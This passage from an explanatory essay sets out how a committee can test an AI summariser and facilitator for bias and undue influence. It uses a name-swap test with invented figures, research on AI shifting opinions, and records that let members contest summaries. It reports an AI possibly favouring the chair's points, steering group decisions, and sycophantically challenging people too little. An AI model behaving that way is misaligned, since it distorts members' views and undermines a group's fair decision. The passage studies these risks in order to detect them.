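G is the number of groups, and d is the size of the effect divided by how much it varies between groups. The two z values set the risk of a false alarm and of missing a real effect. With z values of 2.24 and 0.84 and a d of 0.19, G is 264. A software company could recruit that many groups, and a large city might have enough committees over several years. Without such a test, the library committee can't know whether the AI steers groups like theirs, however well the AI does on the other five tests.

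### One test with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the clerk tests the AI on a discussion in which the chair and the junior member each wrote a statement with five separate points. The AI summarises the discussion 20 times with the real names and 20 times with the two names swapped. Someone who doesn't know which version is which counts how often the points appear. Five points in 20 summaries could appear 100 times, so the counts are also percentages:

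| Invented results | Under the chair's name | Under the junior member's name |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's statement | 88% | 74% |
| The junior member's statement | 81% | 65% |

With the real names, the AI included 88% of the chair's points and 65% of the junior member's, a gap of 23 percentage points. This could be fair if the chair made better points, and swapping the names shows how much of the gap came from the text. The chair's name raised the score by 14 percentage points for one statement and 16 for the other, or 15 on average. The chair's statement scored 7 percentage points higher than the junior member's under one name and 9 higher under the other, or 8 on average. So 15 of the 23 percentage points came from the name and 8 from the text.

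To check whether the 15 could be due to chance, a program can repeatedly shuffle the 40 summaries between the two versions and recalculate the effect of the name each time. If only one in 1,000 shuffles produces an effect that large, chance is a poor explanation.

The committee should decide before the test how large an effect it will tolerate. If the limit is 5 percentage points, this AI fails. An AI doesn't pass just because the test finds no clear effect. With 20 summaries of each version, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so even a measured effect of zero wouldn't rule out a real effect of 5. To reduce the margin to 5, the clerk would need a little over 50 summaries of each version, if points appear in the summaries independently of each other. The clerk should also use several discussions, because the AI may treat one of them unusually well or badly.

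A person should do the counting, or at least check a sample of it. General-purpose models predicted people's ratings poorly in DeliberationBank, and a model may also have the same bias the clerk is looking for.

### What influence is acceptable?

An AI can change a group's decision without steering the group. If the library committee's AI draws out information about the lease penalty and two members then turn against the closure, it has influenced the decision by helping them learn something relevant.

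The charity result could be partly of this kind. The questioning AI mostly checked whether members really agreed and asked them to respond to each other's reasons. Groups that thought harder about the Global Fund for Women may have found fewer reasons to support it. Even in a round without an AI, one member called that charity "too vague". Parisi and colleagues can show that the AI changed the allocations, but not whether members would regret the change if they knew about it.

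To judge an AI's influence, a tester needs a standard for good influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using Deliberative Polls, which survey people before and after a moderated discussion. People can accept this standard if they agree that informed discussion is a legitimate way to change opinion, even if they disagree about which way opinion should move.

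Researchers had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, and measured their views on policy proposals before and after. A quarter of the participants served as a control group and talked about travel instead. The researchers then compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in four earlier polls. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls when people had discussed the topic, but the control group showed no such pattern.

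The spread of opinions narrowed in the polls but widened slightly after the chats, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank only in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated some as much more accurate or enjoyable than others, which is another sign that such ratings are a poor guide to influence.

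Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A model could move opinions in the same direction by worse means, or it could be right to move them the other way if it had better information. The polls also go out of date, and they have their own biases because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing papers. The benchmark's conversations were private chats with one person, so it hasn't yet tested an AI that speaks to a whole group.

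A Deliberative Poll is impractical for a decision about one library branch. The closest substitute would be several groups of residents with the same papers and a skilled human facilitator. If groups with the AI reach different decisions from these, the tester can check whether members changed their minds for a good reason, such as a new fact or an argument they still accept afterwards, or just because the AI repeated a number five times. As a simpler check, the committee can show members a log of the AI's messages after the vote and ask whether anything in it makes them want to reopen the question. Members may overlook an influence even when they read the log, so this check can only supplement the comparison between groups.

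### Why simulated groups are a poor substitute

Replacing group members with AI agents is cheaper than running hundreds of real groups, but it risks making the test unrealistic. In Shao's comparison, about a fifth of the people in the original discussions never posted a message, while only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent. A group of agents therefore gives a facilitator very few quiet members to draw out.

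The agents also agreed too easily. Where everyone in the human group had spoken, 51% of human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of simulated groups in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. If nearly every simulated group agrees anyway, a test can't show whether an AI facilitator helps groups agree or pressures them into it.

When Shao gave the agents a version of the logic puzzle with the same structure but different cards, the share of groups in reasoning mode that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%. The main results come from one model and one type of puzzle, though a second model also agreed too often. Other agents might behave more like people, but a tester would first have to show this by comparing them with real groups of the kind the AI will serve.

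Simulations are still useful for finding obvious faults, such as an AI that interrupts after every message. Unlike simulations, the five tests on stored discussions don't need to predict how people will react, because they examine what the AI writes.

### Who sees the results and how members can object

All seven members should see the test results, including any failures, before they vote on using the AI. If only the chair sees them, the person most likely to benefit from a bias decides whether it matters. The council should see them too, because it will rely on the summaries. Members' real discussions may be confidential, so the published version should use invented discussions or real ones whose authors have agreed to publication.

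Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a form for this kind of information called a *Democratic System Card*. They designed it for processes that give the public a say over AI, such as a citizens' panel that writes rules for a chatbot, but much of it would suit a committee. A full card has three parts:

- a description of how the process works
- an assessment based on a list of questions
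- a judgement of how much power people can safely give the process

The card's questions cover the quality of the process, whether those in authority will act on its results, and whether the public trusts it. Several apply directly to the library committee's AI. Can people outside the process understand and verify how it reached a result? Could someone manipulate it? Who has the power to hold it to its promises? Another question is how well the process would stand up to false claims, including false claims of manipulation. If a member who loses the vote says the AI rigged it, the committee will need records that can confirm or refute the accusation.

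The committee's card could fit on two pages. It would name the model and version, include the full instructions, give the result of each test and list known faults. It might also say that the AI may draft summaries that every member checks, but may not decide which options go on the list. The card should expire when the software company replaces the model, since the results apply only to the version the clerk tested.

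Even an AI that passes every test will sometimes misrepresent a member's view, so members also need a way to contest a summary. Optional corrections aren't enough, given how few people on the HABERMOLT website revised what their AI had written. Each member should have to confirm or correct the description of their view before the committee votes. Tracing each phrase to the contributions it came from, as Zaghouani proposes, would make this easier.

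Each member should decide what they meant, without a vote by the others. A sentence about the whole committee, such as "Members broadly accept that the branch is underused", needs a different rule because it doesn't describe any one member's view. If someone objects, the clerk can replace it with a count of those who agree. If members still disagree about the wording, the clerk can include both versions in the summary. The junior member should be able to send an objection to the clerk privately, since correcting a summary that favours the chair may feel like criticising the chair.

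The clerk should keep a record of the corrections. If the AI has to correct its account of the junior member in four of five meetings but never its account of the chair, the committee has a reason to repeat the name-swap test, even if the AI passed it the first time.
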